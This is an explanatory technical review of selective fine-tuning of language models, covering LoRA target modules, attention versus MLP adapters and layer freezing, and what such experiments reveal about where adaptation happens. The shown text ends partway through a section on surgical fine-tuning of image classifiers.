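# Selective layer and matrix fine-tuning as evidence of where task adaptation happens

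## What can training only part of a model show about where it adapts?

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and trains it further for a narrower purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or answering in a particular style. Training adjusts numbers called weights, and a modern model has billions of them. Engineers often let only some of the weights change, such as those in the last few layers or in one kind of matrix throughout the network. They do this mostly to save memory and computing time, but the choice of part also affects how well the model learns. Some researchers treat this effect as evidence about the network itself. If training one part works and training another fails, the difference might indicate where a capability lies.

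### Layers, modules and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. A layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this:

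$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can use what layer 2 wrote. After the last layer, a final matrix, the output head, converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

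The attention part usually has four weight matrices. For each token, the query and key matrices produce vectors whose match sets how much that token draws on each earlier one. The value matrix produces the content that moves between tokens, and the output matrix turns the weighted mix of values into an update for the residual stream. The MLP usually has three matrices, which combine as

$$W_{\text{down}}\left[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\right]$$

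Here the up and gate matrices expand the vector into a wider space, σ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and the down matrix returns the result to the stream's width. Each of these seven matrices in each layer is a module. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) count 560 modules in the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Older models had no gate matrix, so papers from a few years ago list six modules per layer.

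### Full fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

After each batch of training examples, a backward pass through the network computes the gradient, or how steeply the loss (the measure of error) rises or falls as each weight changes. An optimizer then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Freezing a weight means holding it at its pretrained value while others change. For example, one old recipe for GPT-2 trains the top two layers and freezes the rest.

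A frozen matrix is still used in the forward and backward passes, but it isn't updated. For a square matrix of width N, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning needs about N² multiplications to run the matrix forward, N² to pass the gradient back through it to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. Freezing removes only the last of these. The trained part of a network therefore receives its inputs from frozen weights or sends its outputs into them, and usually does both, so it learns a change that works in combination with those weights.

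Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way of training a small part. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a pretrained matrix W frozen and training a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W is a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, then B is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and A is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. After training, an engineer can add the scaled product to W, which leaves a model of the original shape.

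*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8 as its illustration. At these sizes, W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights, while the two small matrices have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 between them, or 0.39% as many. However, a rank-8 addition responds to at most eight directions in its input and writes to at most eight in its output, so a LoRA experiment limits the form of the change as well as its place.

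The matrices that receive these additions are called the target modules. More generally, the layers or modules that are free to change are called the adaptation site. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, to keep the method simple and train fewer parameters, and left the MLP for later work. Many followed them, and the *LoRA* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library still describes a default that targets the query and value matrices, with a separate setting for all linear modules. Much of the record of where people train models therefore reflects an early choice made for convenience, although later comparisons have often favoured the MLP.

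### The tempting inference

If an engineer trains only module M and the model learns task T, one might naturally conclude that the model computes T in M, or that M stores what T requires.

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, state this inference as an assumption. They assume that if a model reasons well after only its attention output matrices and normalization parameters are trained, the output matrices are crucial to reasoning. Their test used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. They also had to train the token embeddings and the output head, because training otherwise failed to converge.

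| Parts trained | Trainable parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings and head | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| Embeddings, head, attention output | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| Embeddings, head, all four attention matrices | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

Training the output matrices clearly makes a difference here. Training a tenth of the parameters, including the output matrices, matches full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, where both score 0.367, or eleven of 30 competition problems. Full fine-tuning still leads by seven points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table doesn't include a run that trains the MLP without the output matrices, or one that trains everything except the output matrices. If either had also reached 0.367, the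 experiment would give no reason to single out the output matrices.

Shao and Wu also have evidence from transplanting weights. When they copied the output matrices of a reasoning model into the 1.5-billion-parameter model it came from, with no further training, the AIME score rose from 0.067 to 0.200. Copying the MLP, or the query, key and value matrices, reduced it to zero. The same transplant of output matrices helped little at 7 billion parameters. They present their conclusion as a hypothesis, which seems right. A more basic difficulty is that "where adaptation happens" does not mean the same thing for a transplant, a training run and a measurement of weight change.

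### Five meanings of "where"

One meaning of "where" is a capability's computation site, the set of parts that carry it out when the model runs, before any fine-tuning. Researchers look for this site by measuring causal importance, which is how much the output changes when they remove or replace a part's activations (the vectors that part produces). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activations with those saved from the first run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component handles information about which landmark it is. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest.

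Cruder interventions, such as zeroing matrices, are harder to interpret. When Shao and Wu zeroed the query matrices in a middle stretch of a 64-layer model, the model produced nonsense. When they zeroed the output matrices instead, which removes attention's contribution there entirely, it could still hold a sensible conversation. Presumably, attention with zeroed queries still adds an indiscriminate average to the residual stream, which does more harm than adding nothing. The test used very few conversations, but it suggests that whether a part looks vital or dispensable can depend on how it is disabled.

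Before training starts, a researcher can also find where the gradients are large by running a few batches of the new task forward and backward through the model without updating it. A large gradient means that the loss is sensitive to small changes in that weight. A common summary is the empirical Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the training answers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) relates its choice of layers to this quantity. Some LoRA variants also use early gradients. According to Hugging Face, LoRA-GA typically estimates them from 64 to 128 batches and uses them to set the adapter's starting values. These gradients describe only the slope of the loss at the pretrained weights, which may be a poor guide to the slope a thousand steps later.

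Another approach is to measure which weights change most during full fine-tuning, by subtracting the old weights from the new and taking the size of the difference for each layer or module. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this layer by layer for the OLMo 2 family. Shao and Wu did it by module and found that in 14- and 32-billion-parameter models the attention output matrices had changed at least twice as much as any other kind, which is part of why they suspected those matrices in the first place. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) ranks layers by how far their weights moved in a preliminary fine-tuning run, then adds new capacity only to the top-ranked layers. Adding it to nine or ten layers chosen this way worked as well as adding it to all of them.

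Researchers measure representational change by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the activation vectors at each layer. A layer can show a large change even if its own weights stayed the same, because changes to earlier layers alter its input.

Finally, "where" can mean a part whose training alone is enough. This is the only one of the five that selective fine-tuning measures directly.

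These tests need not pick out the same part of the network, as Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) show in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They trained only the biases of RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model. Biases are the constants that a network adds after multiplying by a matrix, and they make up about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Training them alone gave 92.4% accuracy on a standard sentiment task, against 92.3% for full fine-tuning, so the test of sufficiency locates sentiment classification in the biases.

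Panigrahi and colleagues took a model that had gone through ordinary full fine-tuning and copied only its biases back into the pretrained model, which recovered very little of the fine-tuned performance. Copying a different set of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, chosen by an optimization procedure, recovered at least 95% of it. This model can learn the task through its biases, but ordinary training mostly puts the learning in other weights. Where the learning ended up also depended on the training method. The compact set existed after training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but after training with AdamW, a more common optimizer, it appeared only when a penalty discouraged changes to the weights.

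### Sufficiency and necessity

A site is sufficient for learning a task if training it alone, with everything else frozen, reaches the required performance. It is necessary if training everything except that site falls short. A network with one input and two weights is enough to show how far apart these are. Let

$$y = b \cdot a \cdot x, \qquad a = 2,\; b = 3$$

so that the network outputs 6x, and let the new task call for 12x. Train a alone and it goes to 4. Train b alone and it goes to 6. Each weight is sufficient and neither is necessary, and an experimenter who had tried only a would have had no grounds for locating the skill there. Both weights take part in the computation, since setting either to zero wipes out the output. The gradient for a is one and a half times the gradient for b, because each is proportional to the other weight's value, and yet b is just as able to learn the task.

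If a starts at 0 instead, the output is zero for every value of b. Freezing a then makes the task impossible to learn, while training a alone still solves it, so training a is necessary as well as sufficient. Training only a succeeds from both starting points, so an experimenter has to freeze a and train b to tell the two cases apart.

Heimersheim and Nanda draw the same distinction for a model that is running rather than being trained. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests which parts are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying them from a corrupted run into a normal one tests which parts are necessary for it. If component C fires when either A or B does, restoring one of them is enough to bring C back, but corrupting only one doesn't stop it. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one stops it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. They stress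 that neither kind of finding implies the other.

Real models behave like the two-weight network surprisingly often. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by making a rank-one change to the MLP down matrix in one layer. They tried it at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers and measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6, the method's default, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. These eight layers cannot each be the only place that holds the fact. Hase and colleagues had already objected on logical grounds to confirming a location by editing it, since a successful edit does not show whether the same change was possible elsewhere. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes,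 for a newer kind of model, that knowing where recall happens is not enough to tell which layers are best to edit.

The trained part of a model can be too small to store the ability that training improves. Morris and colleagues reduced LoRA to a handful of trainable numbers, which are shared among modules across the network and control the whole update through fixed random matrices. Training 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A method for solving word problems would not fit in 26 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. Because the same numbers act on many modules at once, it is also unclear where in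 the network to locate what the model learned.

Those 13 parameters were also enough only under particular conditions. When Morris and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions, the model reached 83% with the same number of trained parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Whether training a given site is sufficient therefore depends on the training method, base model and parameter budget.

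Whether training only some layers is enough depends on what counts as learning the task. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B invented words for existing concepts, applying LoRA either to all 32 layers or to a block of eight. Training only the early block gave 97.2% accuracy on direct and reworded questions about the new words, close to the 99.7% from training every layer. On questions that required the model to use the words in new ways, training the early block gave about 41%, compared with 85% for all layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati still think the site of a successful adaptation is informative, because training at different sites fails in different ways. However, they interpret their results as showing how intervening at each depth affects behaviour, and decline to infer that any task has its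 own module.

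## Does adapting the MLP matrices work better than adapting the attention matrices?

In most published comparisons, a model learns more from LoRA adapters on its MLP matrices than from adapters on its attention matrices. Some researchers take this as a sign that what the model learns is stored in the MLPs. However, the size of the advantage depends on the model, the task and which attention matrices the comparison includes, and other explanations for it don't involve where a task is stored.

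### The original comparison

When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, they tested which matrices to adapt, but only among the four attention matrices. They used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and compared seven ways of allocating about 18 million trainable parameters. That number allows rank-8 adapters on one kind of matrix in all 96 layers, rank 4 on two kinds, or rank 2 on all four. Hu and colleagues evaluated the results on WikiSQL, in which the model turns an English question into a database query, and MultiNLI, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

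| Matrices adapted | Rank | WikiSQL (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8 | 70.4 | 91.0 |
| Key | 8 | 70.0 | 90.8 |
| Value | 8 | 73.0 | 91.0 |
| Output | 8 | 73.2 | 91.3 |
| Query and key | 4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| Query and value | 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| All four | 2 | 73.7 | 91.7 |

Scores varied between repeated runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI. Hu and colleagues concluded that adapting the query and value matrices together worked best overall, although adapting all four attention matrices did equally well on WikiSQL and slightly better on MultiNLI. The clearest pattern is on WikiSQL, where every placement that included the value or output matrix scored higher than every one that didn't.

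Extra parameters didn't close the gap between adapting the query matrix alone and adapting the query and value matrices together. The query matrix alone scored 70.0% on WikiSQL at rank 64, while the two together scored 73.4% at rank 1, with 1/32 as many trainable parameters.

Hu and colleagues froze the MLP throughout, so their results don't show whether training attention works better than training the MLP. Based on several years of running LoRA models in production, Fomenko and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Note on LoRA* that adapting every matrix usually worked best, though adapting a subset often did about as well. They still advised engineers to start with attention, and to add the embeddings and then the MLP only if performance fell short.

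### Adding the MLP to the comparison

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, compressed a model's frozen weights to four bits each and trained LoRA adapters on top. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, adapters on every matrix could match full fine-tuning, but adapters on only the query and value matrices could not. Their search covered ranks from 8 to 256 and several sets of matrices, including all attention matrices and all MLP matrices. They concluded that the total number of adapters mattered most, without giving the MLP a special role, and that rank made no difference once every matrix had an adapter.

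Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming exercises and tested it on HumanEval, which consists of short coding problems. They compared attention-only, MLP-only and all-module adapters at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The attention-only adapters did worst, and the MLP adapters accounted for most of the gain from adapting everything. They called this "potential evidence" that the MLPs are the main place where learning happens under LoRA, at least on their data. But they compared the adapters at equal rank, and Llama-2-7B's MLP matrices are wider than its attention matrices, so the MLP-only adapters had about 1.4 times as many trainable parameters as the attention-only ones.

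Biderman and colleagues also examined what full fine-tuning does to the weights. After further training on a large body of code, they subtracted the old weights from the new and counted the dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variance in each difference. The MLP matrices needed more dimensions than the attention matrices. This does not by itself show that the MLP learned more, because a change can spread over many dimensions without containing much learning. They found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a spectrum similar to that of a fine-tuned matrix.

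### *LoRA Without Regret*

The AI company Thinking Machines ran the best-controlled comparison of attention and MLP adapters in 2025. It trained Llama and Qwen3 models, mainly on Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. For supervised training it measured loss, which is less noisy than benchmark scores on sampled answers. It also searched separately for each configuration's best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This matters because a rate that suits one set of matrices may be too low for another.

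Attention-only LoRA did significantly worse than MLP-only LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters didn't improve results further. The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and only eight of them process any given token. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter at one eighth of the total rank, which kept the ratio of LoRA parameters to full parameters the same as elsewhere in the model.

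Adapting only the attention matrices also did worse in supervised training on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 at rank 256, and in reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the reinforcement learning setting, the model generates solutions and is rewarded when the final answer is correct. Thinking Machines notes that its results differ in one way from QLoRA's, where adapting both attention and the MLP did better than adapting the MLP alone.

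### Matching the number of parameters

An adapter of rank r on a matrix with input width $d_{\text{in}}$ and output width $d_{\text{out}}$ has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 wide, and its MLP expands this to 14,336. Its keys and values are only 1,024 wide, because each one serves a group of four query heads. For each unit of rank, the adapters in one layer therefore have

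$$\text{attention: } \underbrace{8192}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{5120}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{5120}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{8192}_{\text{output}} = 26{,}624$$

$$\text{MLP: } 3 \times (4096 + 14336) = 55{,}296$$

At equal rank, the MLP adapters therefore have about twice as many parameters as the attention adapters, so attention needs about twice the rank to match that count. Multiplying by 32 layers and by the rank gives the third column below. The fourth column lists the figures Thinking Machines published.

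| Adapters on | Rank | Calculated from matrix sizes (billions) | Published (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 256 | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| MLP | 128 | 0.226 | 0.24 |
| MLP | 256 | 0.453 | 0.49 |
| Attention and MLP | 256 | 0.671 | 0.70 |

The published figures are all slightly higher. An adapter on the output head, which maps 4,096 numbers to scores for 128,256 tokens, would add 0.034 billion parameters at rank 256 and 0.017 billion at rank 128. That would explain the difference in all four rows, but it is inferred from the arithmetic, and Thinking Machines does not report it. With or without that adapter, attention at rank 256 and the MLP at rank 128 have parameter counts within about 4% of each other, and adapting the MLP still worked better. The calculation also indicates that "attention" here means all four matrices, which is not the case in every study.

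### An explanation based on gradients

Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation that draws on work by Malladi and colleagues (2022) on the empirical neural tangent kernel. This is a way of approximating what a small amount of fine-tuning does. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to the trainable weights. If a small training step makes token j more likely, the log-probability of token i changes roughly in proportion to

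$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j$$

The kernel K therefore describes how learning from one example carries over to another. A dot product is a sum over all the weights involved, so K splits into a part from the attention matrices and a part from the MLP matrices:

$$K = K_{\text{attention}} + K_{\text{MLP}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about 176 million of the 218 million weights in each layer, or 81%. If they also account for a similar share of the kernel, training only the MLP should proceed much like full fine-tuning, at least at first, while training only attention would leave out most of the kernel.

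The same reasoning explains why a higher rank might not rescue attention-only training. Consider one matrix at one token position, with input x and with δ as the gradient at its output. Under full fine-tuning, its contribution to the kernel is

$$(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

LoRA starts with B at zero and A random, which makes the contribution proportional to

$$(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(Ax_i \cdot Ax_j)$$

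A random projection roughly preserves dot products, and the approximation improves as the rank increases. Raising the rank of the attention adapters therefore approximates $K_{\text{attention}}$ better, but it never adds $K_{\text{MLP}}$.

Thinking Machines bases its explanation on parameter counts and doesn't report measuring the MLP and attention parts of the kernel. A small matrix with large gradients could contribute more than its size suggests, so the explanation remains untested. If it is right, training the MLP works well largely because the MLP has many parameters, whatever the task.

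### Later tests

Hugging Face's maintainers checked the claim for *Method comparison*, a benchmark of fine-tuning methods from PEFT, the company's fine-tuning library. The benchmark trains a model on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, and tests it on GSM8K. Adapters on the query and value matrices at rank 32 had 9.18 million parameters and scored 48.2%. MLP adapters at rank 10 had 9.46 million and scored 51.3%. Even at rank 8, with 18% fewer parameters than the attention adapters, the MLP adapters scored 50.3%. The rank-10 MLP adapters needed about 11% more memory than the attention adapters, despite having a similar number of parameters.

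This supports the Thinking Machines result, but it is a preliminary test on one machine, and its attention baseline leaves out the output matrix. In a separate Hugging Face guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' work with SmolLM3, LoRA on all modules matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The guide repeats the advice about attention but reports no attention-only run, so it isn't a second replication of the module comparison.

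*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested adapters meant to store a document's content. MLP-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 higher than attention-only adapters on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They also beat adapters applied to all modules in most settings. The paper interprets this as support for the view that such adapters act as factual memory in the MLP.

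The gap between attention-only and MLP-only adapters is at least consistent with that interpretation. The advantage of MLP-only over all-module adapters is harder to use as evidence for it. At equal rank, an all-module model has every adapter the MLP-only model has, and could reproduce any MLP-only solution by leaving its attention adapters at zero. It could still store the facts in the MLP, so its worse score must come from optimisation or generalisation.

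A small study, *Is Attention Enough?*, found no advantage in adapting the MLP matrices as well as the attention matrices. It trained Qwen3-8B on about 25,000 mathematics solutions with rank-8 adapters, using three random seeds for each configuration. Attention-only LoRA averaged 90.55% on GSM8K with adapters about a third the size of those for all-module LoRA, which averaged 90.09%. The author had decided in advance to treat any gap below one point as inconclusive. Losses on held-out solutions were also almost identical at the tested checkpoints, at 0.3363 for both.

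The study has no MLP-only runs, so it can't rank attention against the MLP, but it does show that MLP adapters are sometimes unnecessary. Before training, the model scored 84.5%, and 31 of its 1,319 answers failed because the grader could not find a correctly formatted result. After training, only about four to six answers per run failed this way. Up to two of the six points gained may therefore come from better formatting, which adapters almost anywhere in the network could presumably learn easily. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main reinforcement-learning experiments because the pretraining data of recent Qwen models had already improved their mathematics.

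Adapting only the attention matrices and adapting only the MLP matrices can also perform almost equally well when a model has a single adapter. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers may not follow the usual pattern.

### PLoP's scores for kinds of matrix

Instead of choosing between attention and the MLP as blocks, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, score each of the seven kinds of matrix for a given model and task. Their score, the normalized feature norm, is

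$$\text{NFN}(W,x) = \frac{\|Wz\|}{\|W\tilde{z}\|}$$

Here z is the vector that matrix W receives when the model processes text x, and $\tilde{z}$ is a random vector of the same length. A score near 1 means the matrix amplifies task inputs no more than random ones. The method averages the squared ratio over a sample of the training data and over all layers, then puts adapters on the kinds of matrix with the lowest scores. It needs only about one forward pass and no gradients.

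The reasoning starts from what training does to a matrix. In a simplified version of the usual optimizer, one step changes the output for a training input z as follows:

$$W_{t+1}z = W_t z - \eta\,\|z\|_1\,\text{sign}(\delta)$$

Here η is the step size, $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and δ is again the gradient at the output. Early in training, the added vector is nearly perpendicular to the existing output $W_t z$, so adding it usually makes the output for z longer. A random input has little overlap with the update, so the output for that input barely changes. A high score is therefore evidence of earlier training on similar data. Hayou and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks and find that versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B specialised for mathematics and code have higher scores than the general model.

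Using the score to choose matrices requires the further assumption that a matrix less adapted to the data has more to gain. One could equally suppose that the highest-scoring matrices matter most for the task and should receive the adapters. Hayou and colleagues also tested that alternative, which they call PLoP⁻¹.

For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mathematics, the scores were 2.58 for the query matrices and 2.63 for the key matrices, against 0.97 for value, 0.90 for output, 1.05 for down, 1.11 for up and 1.40 for gate. PLoP would therefore adapt the value, output and down matrices, two from attention and one from the MLP. It chose the same three for Qwen3-1.7B, which Hayou and colleagues trained on MetaMathQA and tested on GSM8K:

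| Matrices adapted in Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised: parameters (millions) | Supervised: GSM8K (%) | Reinforcement learning: parameters (millions) | Reinforcement learning: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, output, down (PLoP) | 43.9 | 75.4 | 10.75 | 75.0 |
| Same, at lower rank | 27.5 | 75.2 | 6.88 | 74.5 |
| Up, gate, down (MLP-only) | 44.0 | 75.0 | 11.01 | 73.6 |
| Query, key, gate (PLoP⁻¹) | 27.5 | 74.6 | 6.88 | 71.4 |
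| Query, key, value | 18.4 | 69.5 | 7.17 | 72.1 |
| All seven | 69.7 | 73.9 | – | – |

The model scored 65.5% before reinforcement learning. PLoP's choice comes first in both experiments, but in supervised training it leads MLP-only training by only 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test questions. On a test of that size, chance alone moves a score near 75% by about 1.2 points, not much less than PLoP's 1.4-point lead in reinforcement learning. PLoP's choice clearly beat MLP-only training on a language-inference task with Qwen2.5-0.5B and did about as well with Llama-3.2-1B. PLoP seems to match MLP-only training and sometimes beat it. When Hayou and colleagues used PLoP's score to choose layers instead of matrix types, the results were inconsistent.

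Even so, in these results a set made up mostly of attention matrices does at least as well as the whole MLP, provided that the attention matrices are the value and output matrices. The "attention" baseline in this study includes the query, key and value matrices but omits the output matrix, which did best on its own in GPT-3. PEFT's baseline omits it too. Attention may therefore seem weak partly because these baselines test its weaker matrices, though this can't explain the Thinking Machines result, which included all four attention matrices.

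### Does better learning in the MLP mean that the task is there?

The simplest rival explanation is that MLP adapters perform better because they have more capacity to store what the model learns. The parameter-matched comparison on Llama-3.1-8B counts against this, and the reinforcement-learning result does so more strongly. Thinking Machines estimates that this kind of training provides about one bit of information per attempted solution. Its MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits. By the calculation above, attention adapters would have 851,968 parameters even at rank 1, so insufficient capacity is an unlikely reason for the worse performance of attention-only training.

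However, equal parameter counts don't guarantee equal useful capacity. In GPT-3, raising the rank of the query adapters from 4 to 64 gave no improvement on WikiSQL. If the attention adapters in Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly, doubling their rank matched the MLP adapters' parameter count but added very little useful capacity.

The shape and role of the matrices offer a more plausible alternative. The kernel argument is one version, in which the MLP has more influence on early learning because it has more weights. Another version concerns what each matrix is able to change. For token i, an attention head (one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer) computes

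$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Training the query and key matrices changes only these weights, so within that layer the head can mix the existing values in new proportions but can't produce new ones. Training the value and output matrices does change the content that the head adds to the residual stream. An MLP adapter also changes content, and can do so through a nonlinear function of each token's vector. This would explain why value and output beat query and key in GPT-3, and why PLoP's mixed sets keep up with the MLP. Comparing sites then also means comparing different kinds of change, and a task may favour one kind without being stored in the matrices that allow it.

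Optimisation is harder to rule out. Fomenko and colleagues found that LoRA needed a higher learning rate when they applied it to a small subset of matrices, so a study that uses the same rate everywhere may put smaller sites at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines avoided this by searching over rates for each configuration, as did Hayou and colleagues in their supervised mathematics experiments. Studies still disagree about the scaling constant α. Biderman and colleagues found that α had to grow with the rank for high ranks to help, and that raising the learning rate instead often made training unstable. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank and could not improve on that setting. If Biderman and colleagues' finding holds more generally, attention at rank 256 was at a slight disadvantage compared with the MLP at rank 128.

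Some differences between sites also come from overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. A smaller site can score higher simply because it limits what the model can memorise. When Hayou and colleagues adapted all seven kinds of matrix in Qwen3-1.7B, training loss was lower than for any other placement, but the model scored lower on the test than when they adapted only the MLP matrices. In *Is Attention Enough?*, held-out loss rose faster for the all-module models than for the attention-only models once training went into a second epoch.

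None of these explanations fully accounts for the MLP's advantage, and some learning, especially of facts, may happen best there. But models also learn well when their MLPs are frozen, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that the task is located in the MLPs. In the reinforcement-learning experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, training only the query, key and value matrices raised the score by 6.6 points, about 80% of the 8.1-point gain from training the MLP.

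An adapter may also mostly strengthen features that the model already has. Hu and colleagues examined the rank-4 change that LoRA learned for a query matrix halfway through GPT-3's layers. The change had a size of 6.91, while the pretrained matrix had a size of 0.32 in the same directions, compared with 0.02 in random directions. The pretrained matrix therefore already contained these directions weakly, and the adapter amplified them by a factor of about 21. Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA brings out features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise. If so, the adapter's location shows where training could amplify a feature, but the feature may come from anywhere earlier in the network.

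## Which layers can be frozen, and does the answer depend on what is being learned?

Engineers can usually freeze most of a model's layers and still teach it much of a new task. Which layers they can freeze depends on the task, but also on the model and how they test the result. For years they mostly froze the first layers and trained the last ones. Studies that also tried the reverse have often found that training the early or middle layers works better.

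### The habit of training the last layers

Training only the last layers made sense for image classifiers. Researchers found that layers near the input responded to edges and corners, while layers near the output responded to features of particular classes. If early layers compute things that any task can use, only the later ones should have to change. Language models seemed to follow the same pattern, since fine-tuning BERT, an early transformer, changed its last few layers most.

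Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, measured how many of the last layers need training. They fine-tuned 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and froze the embeddings and at least the first half of the layers. The 12-layer BERT scored 84.2% on MultiNLI with every layer trained, 82.0% with only the last three trained, and 56.4% with only the output layer trained.

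On most tasks, training three to five layers of a 12-layer model, or six or seven of a 24-layer model, was enough to reach 90% of the full model's quality. The exception was CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Training only the last three layers of the 12-layer BERT gave a CoLA score of 47.5, compared with 58.3 for training all 12. On a sentiment task, the 24-layer models did slightly better with their first 12 to 16 layers frozen.

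Lee, Tang and Lin's results show that training only the last quarter of the network is nearly sufficient for these tasks. They never trained early layers while freezing late ones, so some other quarter might have done as well.

### Surgical fine-tuning in image models

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of a network at a time, including the early blocks. Their models were image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks with three or four blocks and a final layer. Each model was first trained on a large source dataset and then adapted to a small target dataset that differed from it by what they called an input-level, feature-level or output-level shift.

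| Shift | Example | Best part to train | Accuracy, that part only (%) | Accuracy, all parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CIFAR-C: blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | First block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Feature | Entity-30: the same classes, but new kinds of object within them | A middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Output | CIFAR-Flip: the same images, with each label y changed to 9 − y | Last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 |

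The advantage over training everything was sometimes small, such as 0.9 points on ImageNet-C, another set of corrupted images. But the best block to train depended on the kind of shift, which makes intuitive sense. Corruption changes the pixels but not the relation between objects and labels, so a model only needs to repair its early processing. Flipping the labels leaves every visual feature valid and changes only the final mapping from features to labels.

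Lee, Chen and colleagues made this argument precise for a network with two layers,

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

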